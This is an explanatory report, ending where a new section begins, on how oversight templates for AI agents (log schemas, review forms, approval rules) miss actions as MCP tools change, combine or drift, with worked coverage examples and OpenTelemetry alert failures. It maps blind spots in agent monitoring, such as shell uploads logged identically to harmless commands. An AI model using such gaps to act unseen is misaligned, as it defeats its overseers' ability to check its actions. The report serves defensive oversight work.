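# Fixed oversight templates and an AI agent's growing action space

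## Oversight templates, action spaces and coverage gaps

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools. It can run code, search a database, send a message or move money, often taking many steps in a row without a person choosing each one. The people responsible for an agent oversee it with fixed templates, such as log formats, review forms, checklists and approval rules, written for the actions the agent can take at the time. Months later, the agent has more tools and some of the old ones work differently, but the templates are the same. A form may still be completed without errors while describing only part of what the agent does.

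### Agents, tool calls, logs and reviews

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, also defines an agent by its tools. The reason given is that an outsider can learn a lot about what an agent does from the tools it uses.

A model receives a text description of each tool it can use. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a program called an MCP server sends out a list of tool definitions, each giving a tool's name, description and parameters. The model responds with a tool call, which names one tool and gives values for its parameters. For example, an email tool might take a recipient, a subject and a body. When the model makes a call with all three, the server sends the email and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next call.

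Software around the agent can log each call as a line. The log schema specifies the fields in each line, such as the time, the tool's name and the outcome, and the values they may hold. People can also look at the actions themselves. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) use "human oversight" to mean any mechanism by which people monitor an automated system, validate its work, step in or overrule it. In practice, a reviewer either approves a call before it runs or checks finished work using a form.

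The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that client software log tool use for audit and that a person always be able to refuse a call. The EU AI Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties. As *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out, Article 12 requires automatic logs from high-risk systems and Article 14 requires effective oversight by people, so keeping a log does not by itself meet the duty of oversight.

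Outsiders can find out much more about the logs than about the reviews. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public research papers, manuals and governance documents on agents. Records of the agent's steps were clearly visible in 37, while the placement of checkpoints, where a person or a rule can stop an action, was clearly visible in 6. Operators may have unpublished controls, so the count does not show how often checkpoints are missing in real deployments.

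### Templates and gaps

An oversight template is any fixed structure, with categories chosen in advance, that people use to record or review an agent's actions, such as a log schema, a review form, a checklist or an approval rule.

An agent's action space is everything it can do with the tools and permissions it has at a given time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common kinds of action: calls to tools with set parameters, code that the agent writes and runs, requests to web services, clicks and keystrokes on a screen, and plain text addressed to a person or another agent. A template cannot have a row for every possible action, since an email tool alone allows an endless number of emails. Templates therefore use action types, which are classes of actions with the same kind of effect, such as sending a message or moving money, whichever tool performs them.

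A coverage gap is a type of action that the agent can perform but that no field, question or rule in the template fits. Some gaps are noticed immediately. For example, the logging software rejects a record because the tool name is not one of its permitted values, and someone has to find out why. A silent gap raises no error, so the records look complete.

A hypothetical office agent starts work with 12 tools, and its reviewer has a form with one row for each. Then the company adds a payment tool, and the agent uses it to pay an invoice. The reviewer ticks all 12 rows, then signs and files a completed form that has no record of the payment.

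### How a template falls behind

The payment tool is the plainest case of a coverage gap, because it is a new action with no category. Approval rules can have the same gap. Shi and DiFranzo mention an agent that has a checkpoint for deleting files but none for sending messages. In a log schema, the gap may be a single missing field. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a log cannot show whether an agent kept a rule if the relevant records have no field for a fact the rule depends on. For example, if no relevant record has a field for the amount, the log cannot show whether the agent kept a rule that payments above €1,000 need a manager's approval, however many entries it has. The paper concedes that the result is not deep, but it means that one omission in the schema can make a whole class of rules impossible to check.

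A tool can also change while its row on the oversight form stays the same. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes such a change in Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a parameter for the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call remained valid, so the change was backward compatible. But a rule about permitted commands that was written for one interpreter no longer settles what may run once the agent can pick another. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients and security scanners and neither saw nor found documentation of any that asks for fresh approval when a tool's parameters widen, though they could not determine the answer for two of the eight.

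In that case the tool definition at least shows the change. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) collects cases in which the call stays the same but its effect changes. In GitHub's MCP server, a call to create a code repository that gives only a name makes a private repository under version 1.4 and a public one under version 1.3. A company that rolls back from 1.4 to 1.3 gets public repositories from calls meant to make private ones, and a template row headed "created a repository" is ticked either way. The two versions have different definitions, so a careful comparison would catch this change. Comparing definitions would not catch the change in DBHub, a database server. An older release altered the database even in read-only mode and a newer one rejected the same call, while the definition, as Kim and Kang treat it, was unchanged. Changes under a stable name are not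 rare. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, found that 40.6% of those with more than one version had changed meaning or destination while keeping their identifiers.

Gaps that come from combining tools are harder to see, because every row on the form can be correct. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that makes web requests. Each passes its own security check, but an agent with both can read an internal document and send it to a server outside the company. A form with one row per tool doesn't cover that combination.

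It is less clear how often this matters. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined skills, which are add-on packages for agents, and estimated that 18.2% of the pairings its method flagged were real combined risks, although each skill was safe by itself. The share among all pairings could be far lower. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 66 with 12 tools to 190 with 20, and longer sequences add more. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the possible sequences beforehand because agents are flexible by design. The form therefore needs a question about the outcome, such as whether internal data left the company, because adding more rows per tool will not close this kind of gap.

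Missing categories, changed meanings and combinations are faults in the template itself. Oversight can also fail through low fidelity, when the template has the right item but nobody carries it out. Fidelity is the extent to which steps recorded as done were actually done, and it can be poor even in an operating theatre. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared the records of 45 operations with video and found that 89% of checklist items were recorded as done but only 47% were done on video. People who supervise agents are prone to a similar problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users get so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

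The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A reviewer who ticks rows unread will not improve when the form gets longer, and may well get worse. Training, or fewer and better-timed requests, might help there, but the most conscientious reviewer in the company can still miss the office agent's payments, since no row directs anyone to look for them. (The term "record fidelity" in Nian and colleagues means something else, namely the share of the necessary fields that a log keeps for each action it records.)

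### Three measures of coverage

After six months, the invented office agent has 20 tools. Ten are unchanged, 2 have changed and 8 are new. The form still has its original 12 rows. In one month the agent makes 10,000 calls: 9,200 to unchanged tools, 500 to changed ones and 300 to new ones. Sixty of these calls are irreversible, meaning nobody can undo their effect. Forty of them are payments through one of the new tools, and the other 20 use unchanged tools.

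How much of this the form covers depends on what we count. Suppose the form covers a tool only if one of its rows still fits that tool, and assume for now that only the 10 unchanged tools meet this condition.

| What one counts | With a fitting row | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Calls in the month | 9,200 | 10,000 | 92% |
| Irreversible calls in the month | 20 | 60 | 33% |

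One formula produces all three figures. Let *c* be 1 for a tool with a fitting row and 0 for any other tool, and give each tool a weight *w*. Then

coverage = Σ(*w* × *c*) / Σ*w*

where the sums run over all 20 tools. Setting every weight to 1 gives the share of tools. Using the number of calls to each tool as its weight gives the share of calls, and using the number of irreversible calls gives the share of those.

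The 92% is accurate and rests on the most data, so someone who wants a single number for a report will probably pick it. But it weights each tool by how often the agent uses it, and the people who wrote the form designed it around the work the agent did all day. That work still makes up most of the traffic, so the figure stays high almost regardless of what the company adds. The 40 payments count as 0.4% of all calls, whether they move €50 or €5 million.

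Real traffic looks similarly lopsided. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A template that missed only these would still cover 99.2% of calls. The 0.8% is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones, but coverage would stay high for any similarly small share. In the same sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, but that figure doesn't show whether the person had a form or rule that covered the action. Anthropic cautions that reassuring averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

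Two possible repairs to the office form show how much the measures can differ. Both examples assume that the 40 payments are the only calls to the payment tool. Adding one row, for payments, raises coverage to 55% of tools, 92.4% of calls and 100% of irreversible calls. Correcting both outdated rows and adding a row for every new tool except the payment tool takes far more work. It raises coverage to 95% of tools and 99.6% of calls, but leaves coverage of irreversible calls at 33%.

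The 33% figure also has weaknesses. It is based on 60 calls, and in a month with 10 payments instead of 40 it would be 67% with no change to the form. Somebody also has to decide which calls are irreversible, and a tool that nobody has examined yet has no such label. The share of tools is a cruder measure, but it includes a dangerous new tool before the agent first uses it, while the other two figures leave that tool out until then.

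Deciding whether a changed tool still fits its row also takes judgement. Ameur and colleagues distinguish harmless parameters, such as a limit on the number of results, from those that determine what an action affects, where data goes or how the action runs. If both changes to the office agent's tools were harmless, the form would cover 60% of tools and 97% of calls, but still only 33% of irreversible calls.

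Other definitions of coverage are more lenient. Nian and colleagues' "action coverage rate" counts an action as covered if the log holds any field about it. If the office agent's log keeps the name of every tool the agent calls, then every action, including payments, counts as covered and the rate is 100%. They warn that such rates can hide how much is missing. For example, a log that shows 90% of the phases of a run may lack one step or a thousand.

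None of the figures in the table measure combinations of calls. If the form has suitable rows for the file reader and the web client, every call to either tool counts towards coverage, including the two calls that together sent a document outside the company.

Low fidelity reduces effective coverage further. If the reviewer examines 16 of the 20 irreversible calls that have a row and ticks the other 4 without reading them, only 16 of the 60 irreversible calls, or 27%, get a real check. Examining all 20 would raise that to only 33%. Adding a row for payments would raise it to 80%, or 48 of 60, even if the reviewer still examined only 80% of the calls that have a row.

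## How an agent's action space grows

In the office agent example, the company itself connected all eight new tools. An agent's action space can also grow without any decision by the company, such as when an outside supplier edits a tool, an employee installs an add-on, or the agent writes a script and reuses it. Most of these changes trigger no notice, and whoever maintains the review form may not know about them.

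### Tools that the operator adds

The operator, the company or person who runs the agent, often adds tools by connecting another MCP server. This single decision usually adds several tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, or about nine per server. An operator who connects a server for one function may give the agent eight others.

The software doesn't notify reviewers when someone adds a server to the configuration, so a reviewer finds out only if a colleague passes the news on. Adding a server does usually change a file, which a company can watch for edits. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that connect AI models to MCP servers and found that 85.2% keep their list of servers in a file. The applications have no common name for this file, so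 a company that uses several has to find each one separately.

The decision to connect a tool matters a lot because a person may not be asked again before the tool runs. In the same study, 77.2% of the applications had a way to switch servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% paused for a person's approval before running a tool. Most of the others let the model call any enabled tool.

### Tools that an outside server changes

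When another organisation publishes or runs the server, its developers decide what the tools do. An operator who has installed a copy gets any changes with the next update. If the organisation runs the server on its own machines, the agent's next call uses the new version without the operator installing anything.

Kim and Kang found a changed default in the Azure MCP Server, much like the one in GitHub's server. After an update, a call that omitted the public network access setting no longer enabled that access.

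Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the July 2026 specification that covers tools, allows a server's tool list to change over time. Servers that have declared support for change notices "should" send one when the list changes, a recommendation weaker than the "must" used elsewhere in the specification. Many servers probably declare support, since the official TypeScript library does so automatically, according to Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*.

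The server sends the notice only if the client, the software that connects the agent to the server, has requested it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a client opens a long-lasting connection and specifies which types of notice to receive, and the server must not send any other type. If the client never requests the notice, the server can replace every tool on its list without sending one and still comply with the specification.

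The notice says only that the list has changed, without naming a tool or giving the old definition. To find the change, the client has to request the list again and compare it with a saved copy, if anyone kept one. The message also passes between two programs. The specification recommends that applications show people which tools the model can use, but a current list doesn't by itself show what is new.

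A client can also miss the notice. If the connection to a server on the same computer drops, the client has to subscribe again, because the server keeps no record of the earlier subscription. For servers reached over the web, the July version removed redelivery of missed messages, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The same version requires each tool list to include a hint about how long the client can treat it as fresh, such as the five minutes in the specification's example. A client that fetches the list again whenever that time runs out will find changes even if it receives no notices.

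The specification allows the tool list to depend on the credentials in the request, so a reviewer who fetches it with a personal login may see different tools from the ones the agent has. If a tool's behaviour changes but its definition does not, as in DBHub, the list stays the same and this notice does not cover the change.

Even when a client receives notice that a server's tools have changed, it may not act on it. *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a post on the Cursor coding tool's user forum, describes a test server that started with one tool, added a second and sent the notice. Cursor's command-line program did not fetch the new list, so the second tool was unavailable until the user restarted the session. The post reports the same behaviour in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This is one user's report, and the companies may have fixed the problem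 since. But if a client works this way, the agent gets the new tool at the next restart, when nothing marks it as new.

Most public servers don't yet follow the July rules. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, probed a random sample of 1,000 registry entries on 24 November 2026. They could identify the protocol version for 549, of which 400 showed only the older protocol. Servers on older versions can also send a notice when their tool lists change, but they use a different channel, so an operator with both old and new servers needs client software that handles both channels.

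### How often servers change

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, compared successive versions of tools. They obtained 9,273 versions from the published histories of 515 servers that would still run. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and retired another 22.1%, so a form written for the first versions would still match 45.4% of those tools exactly. The average number of tools per server also tended to rise.

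These percentages cover whole version histories rather than a fixed period, so they don't give a monthly rate. They also count any modification, including rewritten descriptions, which were among the most common changes and may leave a tool's effects unchanged.

An update to an agent's tools can change what the agent does even if it adds no new powers. Liu and colleagues gave 12 models the same tasks before and after several rounds of simulated updates. After five rounds, the task score of GPT-5.4, one of the stronger models in the test, had fallen by 13.7%. In one task, a new parameter description led an agent to look up station codes before searching for trains. The agent then searched between only two stations, although the user wanted all trains between two cities. A checklist based on the usual steps of a task can go out of date in this way.

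New tools may be a bigger part of the problem than altered ones. Ameur and colleagues compared 228 pairs of successive releases and found 907 added tools, about four per pair, and 580 changes to the parameters of existing tools that left every old call valid. Of those 580 changes, 84 (14.5%) added or widened a parameter whose wording suggested wider authority, such as a path to local files. All 84 were in six servers, and two software packages accounted for 62 of them. Most operators will therefore seldom see this kind of widening, though users of a few servers may see a lot of it.

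Kraishan's census, *Same Name, Different Server*, covers far more servers but records less about each one. It includes all 21,643 servers in the official registry as of August 2026 and compares successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed what they advertise, including the 40.6% mentioned earlier, whose changes were silent because their identifiers stayed the same.

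The comparison covered each server's description, its software package names and the web addresses where it runs, but not the behaviour of its tools. None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition. The count of silent changes is therefore a poor guide to changes in the action space. Many of the changes are new descriptions, which 36.4% of the servers had and which the registry limits to 100 characters, but a server could have replaced all its tools without being counted. The most worrying change the census could detect was a server moving to a different host under the same name, which 370 servers did. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

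The 51.1% is also a share of only the servers that had published at least two versions. As a share of the whole registry, it is 21%. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed registry entries over a fixed 89-day period and found less change. Three quarters of the entries with enough observations never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way.

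Bharti's monthly figure is more useful than the census for deciding how often to check for changes, though neither includes tool lists. Suppose an agent uses five servers, and each server's entry has an 11.9% chance of changing in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.881⁵, or about 47%. A few servers account for most of the changes, so the real figure for a particular agent could be much higher or lower.

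### General-purpose tools

An agent's action space can grow without any change to its tool list. Suppose one of the office agent's original 12 tools is a web browser, and an accountant saves the company's bank password in it. The agent can now move money. The accountant may not realise that saving the password widened the agent's action space. No program sends a notice, because the browser tool's name, description and parameters have not changed.

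An agent with a command shell can do more whenever someone installs a new program on the computer. A general-purpose tool can reach whatever is in its environment, which changes all the time. Stein gives the example of an AI assistant that can open a user's Google Drive with a dedicated tool, a browser where the user is logged in, or code that uses an access token. A form that lists only the dedicated tool would miss the other two routes.

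Stein's study suggests that action tools, which directly change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance, are becoming more important. It covers public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. An AI model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that reason about it and action tools. Fourteen human experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Over the 16 months, action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65%.

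"Use" here means downloads, which Stein could match to 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Each download counts as one use of every tool on the server, whether or not an agent ever called them. The calculation leaves out servers that need no download. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The direction of the change is probably more reliable than the exact shares.

Growing use of browsers and other tools for operating a computer drove much of the rise. General-purpose tools went from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose downloads involved tools that act. Yet they make up only 14.3% of published tools, so counting tool names would greatly understate their use. Stein's method can count these tools but can't show what agents do with them.

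Narrow-purpose tools have also spread. The number of public servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, so the office agent's payment tool is not unusual.

### Skills and plug-ins

Users can extend an agent too. A skill may contain only instructions for combining tools the agent already has. For instance, a skill for filing tax returns might guide an agent with a browser through a government website. The agent could already reach the site, so the skill doesn't strictly expand its action space, but it makes the agent far more likely to file a return. A plug-in with its own code or MCP server adds new tools.

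The user who installs the add-on knows about it, but the operator may not. ChatMCP, an application that Majeed and colleagues describe, keeps its list of servers in a file on the user's device or, in the web version, in the browser's storage. A central security team would have to inspect each device to notice a new entry. The protocol's notice covers only changes to the tool list of a server that the client already uses. It therefore does not alert the operator when a user connects a new server or adds a skill made only of text, which changes no server's tool list.

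### Tools and agents that the agent creates

An agent that can run code can write a script, save it and run it again the following week. The script is in effect a new tool, but a log that records tool names shows only another call to the code runner. No one is notified, and perhaps no person has read the script.

An agent's call can also add a tool to the official list. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's Python library, calling one tool makes the server add a second, which produces reports. The server then notifies only the clients that asked for such notices. It isn't clear how freely servers may do this, since the specification forbids the list from changing as a side effect of other requests on the same connection.

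Nobody seems to have measured how often agents extend themselves in these ways. The nearest figure is Stein's estimate that the share of new MCP servers built with help from AI coding agents rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for labelled traces in each server's code repository, such as a coding agent's signature on a change, so the true share is probably higher. But in most cases a person presumably decided to build and publish the server. The figure shows that writing a tool now takes little effort, which makes growth by every other route easier. Stein also notes that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents build their own as they need them.

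Starting another agent can widen the action space without any new code. If the office agent can delegate a task to an agent that has an email account, it can get emails sent without an email tool of its own. Its log may have a single line for the delegation, with the emails recorded elsewhere or not at all. The second agent may also belong to a different company. If that company gives it a new tool, the office agent can do more than before, and its operator learns of the change only if the other company tells them.

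### How combinations multiply

Each new tool can combine with every tool the agent already has. With *n* tools, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each tool can pair with *n* − 1 others and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice. An agent with 12 tools has 66 possible pairs, and the number of possible groups of three grows even faster as tools are added.

| Tools | Pairs | Groups of three |
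|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 220 |
| 13 | 78 | 286 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |

The office agent now has 67% more tools than at the start and nearly three times as many pairs of tools. Of the 190 pairs, 124 include at least one of the eight new tools, so they did not exist when the company wrote the form. Only 45 pairs consist of two original tools that have not changed.

Most pairs are harmless. A calendar and a currency converter, for instance, are no more dangerous together than apart. A pair could leak a document, as in the earlier example, if one tool reads internal data and the other sends data out. If no tool does both, the number of such pairs is the number of readers times the number of senders. If the original 12 tools included four readers and one sender, 4 of the 66 pairs could leak a document. If the 20 tools include six readers and three senders, 18 of the 190 pairs could. That is still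 under a tenth of the total, but it is more than four times as many as before, and each additional sender would add six.

This calculation also leaves out general-purpose tools. A command shell can read a file and send it away in a single call, so it creates the same risk without a second tool.

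## How log schemas lose actions they were not written for

When the office agent pays its first invoice, the payment tool can record the payment accurately. That record passes through several programs before a person sees it, and each has its own rule for a field or value it doesn't recognise. A program may keep the new item, drop it, cut it short, replace it with a default or reject the whole record. The people who read the log often see no error.

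### One record from the agent to the alert

Suppose the company's log schema has fields only for the time, the tool and the action type, which must be "read", "write" or "message". The developer of the payment tool adds an amount field and a fourth action type, "payment". The first payment record has the time 14:02, the tool "pay_invoice", the type "payment" and the amount €4,800.

The agent's own code can cause the first loss. LangChain4j, a Java library for building AI applications, converts its names for AI providers into standard ones. According to LangChain4j's *Enum Class OTelGenAiProviderName*, the library labels any provider missing from its list "unknown". Logging code that treated action types the same way would file the payment as "unknown", and a search for payments would miss it. A sudden rise in "unknown" entries would still suggest that the agent has started doing something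 new.

OpenTelemetry, the open standard for records of what software does, sets limits at this stage too. By default, its libraries keep up to 128 attributes (fields) in each record and discard the rest. They shorten long text values only if the operator sets a maximum length. With a maximum of 200 characters, the log would omit a file upload that starts at character 300 of a shell command, so the command could look harmless. The record includes the number of discarded attributes but not their names, and it doesn't include a count of shortened values.

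The program then encodes the record to send it on. Three widely used formats treat the new field and the new value differently.

| Format | Field missing from the schema | Value outside a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| JSON Schema | Passes, unless the schema forbids extra fields | Fails the check |
| Protocol Buffers | An older program keeps it but cannot read it by name | An older program keeps it or reads a default, depending on the kind of list |
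| Avro | The reading program skips it | The reading program uses the list's default, or reports an error if there is none |

JSON Schema only defines which records are valid. The software that runs the check determines what happens to a record that fails. If it discards a payment record, the payment never reaches the log, and the only trace may be an error message in another file.

With Protocol Buffers, Google's compact binary format, an older program can pass the amount on intact if it writes the record out in the same format, but the amount is lost if the program converts the record to JSON. If the action type is a closed list of values, a program that reads a value it doesn't recognize gets the default, normally the first value on the list. If "read" comes first, the payment is falsely recorded as a read, which is worse than a blank. Google recommends putting a neutral "unspecified" value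 first.

Next, the record may go to a collector, a program that gathers records from many sources and forwards them. Some operators give the collector a list of permitted fields to keep personal data out of the log. The collector deletes every other field, including the new amount.

A collector can also miss a whole group of records. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs on the user's computer or in the cloud and can send records to a company's collector. Anthropic warns that cloud sessions send nothing if the collector's address doesn't meet certain requirements, such as starting with "https://". An administrator can still save an address that doesn't meet them, and sessions on users' computers can still send records to it. Someone who tests the setup on a laptop will see records arrive and may conclude that everything works.

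Companies use Anthropic's Compliance API to retrieve records of what their staff did with Claude, fetching them at intervals. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that a program can permanently miss a session if it requests only those active since exactly its previous run, because Anthropic may not have finished indexing the session's last call at the time of that run. It recommends overlapping the periods by a few minutes.

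The log store's settings also affect whether an action is recorded and whether a search can find it. Elasticsearch, a widely used store, indexes unfamiliar fields by default, which makes them searchable. An operator can instead configure it to reject records with new fields, or to keep the fields without indexing them. If the payment amount isn't indexed, anyone who opens the record can read it, but a search for payments above €1,000 won't find the record. For new text fields, the default settings allow exact matching only on values of up to 256 characters, so an exact search for a longer shell command returns nothing even though the command is in the store.

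The last steps are the query and the alert. In most log stores, a search on a field that no record contains returns zero results and no error, so an alert set to fire when the count is above zero does not fire. A warning for missing data may not help either, because zero is a valid count.

### A renamed field and a reassuring zero

Schema drift occurs when the fields, names or meanings of records change but the programs that read them are not updated to match. For example, version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's naming conventions for AI fields, released in mid-2025, renamed the AI provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. The value for the company xAI also changed from "xai" to "x_ai", according to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which lists the fields and their permitted values.

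Suppose a company has not approved xAI's models, and an alert fires if any record from the past day has `gen_ai.system` equal to "xai". The company's agents make 1,000 model calls a day, 40 of them to xAI, so the alert fires every day. Then a developer switches the logging library to the new convention. All 1,000 calls still produce records, but none of them match the alert. A manager who has been asking staff to stop using xAI sees the daily count fall from 40 to zero and will probably conclude that they have stopped.

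The agents may not all switch conventions at once. Suppose 10 of the 40 calls come from an agent that still uses the old convention, 24 from one that follows the new convention, and 6 from one that combines the new field name with the old value. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, found this last error in the OpenLIT library.

| Field searched | Value searched | xAI calls found |
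|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.system` | xai | 10 |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | xai | 6 |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | x_ai | 24 |
| Either | Either | 40 |

A fall from 40 to 10 looks like staff gradually following the rule, whereas a fall to zero might make somebody suspicious. A partial repair doesn't help much, because someone who learns the new field name but not the new value finds 6 calls, fewer than the outdated alert does.

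The company could instead write the alert to catch any provider not on an approved list. Whether that works depends on the log store. In a SQL database, a comparison with a missing value is never true, so records without the old field drop out and the alert again counts zero. In Elasticsearch, a search that excludes the approved providers also returns records that lack the field. After a complete switch to the new convention, the alert would fire for all 1,000 calls, a false alarm that somebody would look into.

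A simple way to tell a real zero from a broken query is to count the model calls whose records lack the field the alert uses. In the example, that count rises from 0 to 1,000 on the day of the switch.

### Conventions that are still changing

To prevent unexpected schema changes, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends that existing logging libraries keep producing their current version of the conventions by default. Users can opt in to the newest version with a setting, and the library should then stop producing the old one. Drift therefore often begins when a developer deliberately opts in, and that developer may not be the person who maintains the alerts.

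OpenTelemetry's conventions changed in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*. Version 1.37 changed how records store conversations, 1.38 added fields for tool definitions and the details of tool calls, 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and 1.40 introduced a separate kind of record for retrieving documents. Version 1.41 required the name of a tool-call record to include the tool's name, so a search for records named exactly "execute_tool" could stop finding them.

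Most of these changes are additions that make the conventions better at describing agents, but existing queries don't search the new fields. Alerts that a company wrote for version 1.37 won't use the tool details in 1.38 until someone rewrites the alerts.

Such changes also happen outside AI. OpenTelemetry's *Releases* shows that version 1.26 renamed several database fields, including the one for query text, and merged four fields for tables and similar collections into one.

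OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers ordinary model calls such as chat, has the status "Development", as does every AI-specific field it lists for those calls. The few fields marked as stable are general ones, such as the server's address. Secondary sources disagree about whether the AI conventions are now stable. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, contradicts OpenTelemetry by describing the parts for chat and embeddings (numerical representations of text) as mature and only the agent and tool parts as still in development.

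The conventions have since moved to a separate repository, and the project no longer maintains the old page, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the move took place in June 2026 and that the conventions were still marked as Development on 21 August, with no official release. An undated copy of the new repository's front page also shows no releases, and has only the word "TODO" under "Schema URL". A schema URL identifies the version of the conventions that a record follows, which helps software translate old names into new ones.

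So the conventions were not stable as of late August 2026. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry as a whole graduated that May from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's programme for maturing projects. That status doesn't extend to each of its conventions. Also that May, OpenTelemetry's collector gained a feature for converting AI records to a common form. Such a feature could spare a company from rewriting every alert, provided someone keeps the conversion rules up to date.

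### Libraries that depart from the conventions

Even a fixed convention would not guarantee consistent records, because each logging library implements it differently. Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, reviewed and ranked more than a dozen tools in May 2026. The ranking is openly personal and does not count affected users, but it describes faults specifically enough to check. Groves warns that "attribute name mismatches produce zeros in dashboards with no errors".

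According to Groves, OpenInference and Langfuse take records that follow the convention and replace the standard field names with their own. This works in log stores built for those names, but a standard query elsewhere finds nothing. The AI module for Drupal, the website software, also used its own field names, such as "provider" and "model". Drupal's *[Layer 2] Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions (gen_ai.*)* proposes producing both the module's names and the standard ones for a while so that existing queries keep working.

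Other tools use the right field names but the wrong data type. Spring AI, a Java framework, sends every value, including numbers, as text. If a payment tool did the same with amounts, a log store that compared them as text would sort "10000" before "5000", and an alert for payments above €5,000 would miss one of €10,000.

OpenLIT's treatment of tool calls may matter more for overseeing agents than its provider names. The convention calls for a separate record for each tool call, but OpenLIT stored tool calls as extra fields in the larger operation's record. An alert that counts tool-call records would count zero, however many tools the agent used.

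Groves also found libraries that follow the current version closely, including Pydantic AI and Microsoft's Agent Framework. LiteLLM, which can connect to many AI providers, produces both the old and new provider fields, so an alert on either field name can work. Groves expected quality to vary most in logging code that companies write for themselves, and recommended inspecting the raw records instead of trusting a claim of compatibility. OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool can check field names against the official list.

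Log records also change when developers edit the code that writes them, even if the logging convention stays the same. Kabinna, Bezemer and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the stability of logging statements*, studied four large open-source Java applications and found that 20% to 45% of the logging statements changed during their lifetime. The median time from adding a statement to its first change was between 1 and 17 days, depending on the application. The study predates today's agents, and many such edits would not affect an alert. But developers whose programs depend on the exact wording of a log line should expect that line to change.

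### Correct records that miss the action

A log can follow its schema and still not show what the agent did. In OpenTelemetry's conventions, every tool call has the same operation name, "execute_tool", and a separate field gives the tool's name. That name reveals a lot about what the agent did with a narrow tool such as "pay_invoice", but very little about what it did with a shell.

Suppose the office agent runs two shell commands. One lists the files in a folder and the other uploads a customer file to an outside server.

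| Field | Listing a folder | Uploading a customer file |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | execute_tool | execute_tool |
| Tool | shell | shell |
| Outcome | success | success |
| Command | not recorded | not recorded |

The two records are identical apart from details such as the time. A validator would accept both, and a completeness report would show every required field filled in. But Nian and colleagues' proof implies that nobody could use these records to check a rule about uploads.

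The conventions do have a field for a tool call's arguments, which would include the command. But arguments can contain passwords, customer data or private messages, and Greptime notes that libraries record them only where privacy policies permit. Current versions of Cowork likewise leave shell commands, file paths and web addresses out of exported records unless an administrator turns on a setting for tool details. Privacy is a good reason not to record everything, but a company that leaves the setting off should not rely on the log to check what the shell did.

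Recording the command helps only if the command describes the action. When the agent runs a saved script, the command may contain only the script's file name.

In Claude Science, Anthropic's desktop app for research, one tool name covers many actions. The app reaches outside services by running code through a tool called "repl", so every such call appears in the transcript under that name, and the service's name appears only inside the code. Cowork and Claude Code instead name each service in the tool call. A search written for Cowork's tool names would therefore return no results in Claude Science transcripts, even if the app had used the same services.

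Anthropic therefore advises reviewers to search the code. By default, the Compliance API returns only the first 10,000 bytes of the code, which may not include the relevant call, but reviewers can request up to about a megabyte. The API marks any text it has cut, so reviewers can tell when some is missing. The service's reply appears in the transcript only if the code printed it.

A log may also leave out which tools the agent had. OpenTelemetry has an optional field for the full list of tool definitions. Earlier versions of its conventions advised against filling in the field by default because of its size, while the current wording advises only against including the optional parts. Without the list, a log shows only the tools the agent used.

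### Claude Cowork in 2026

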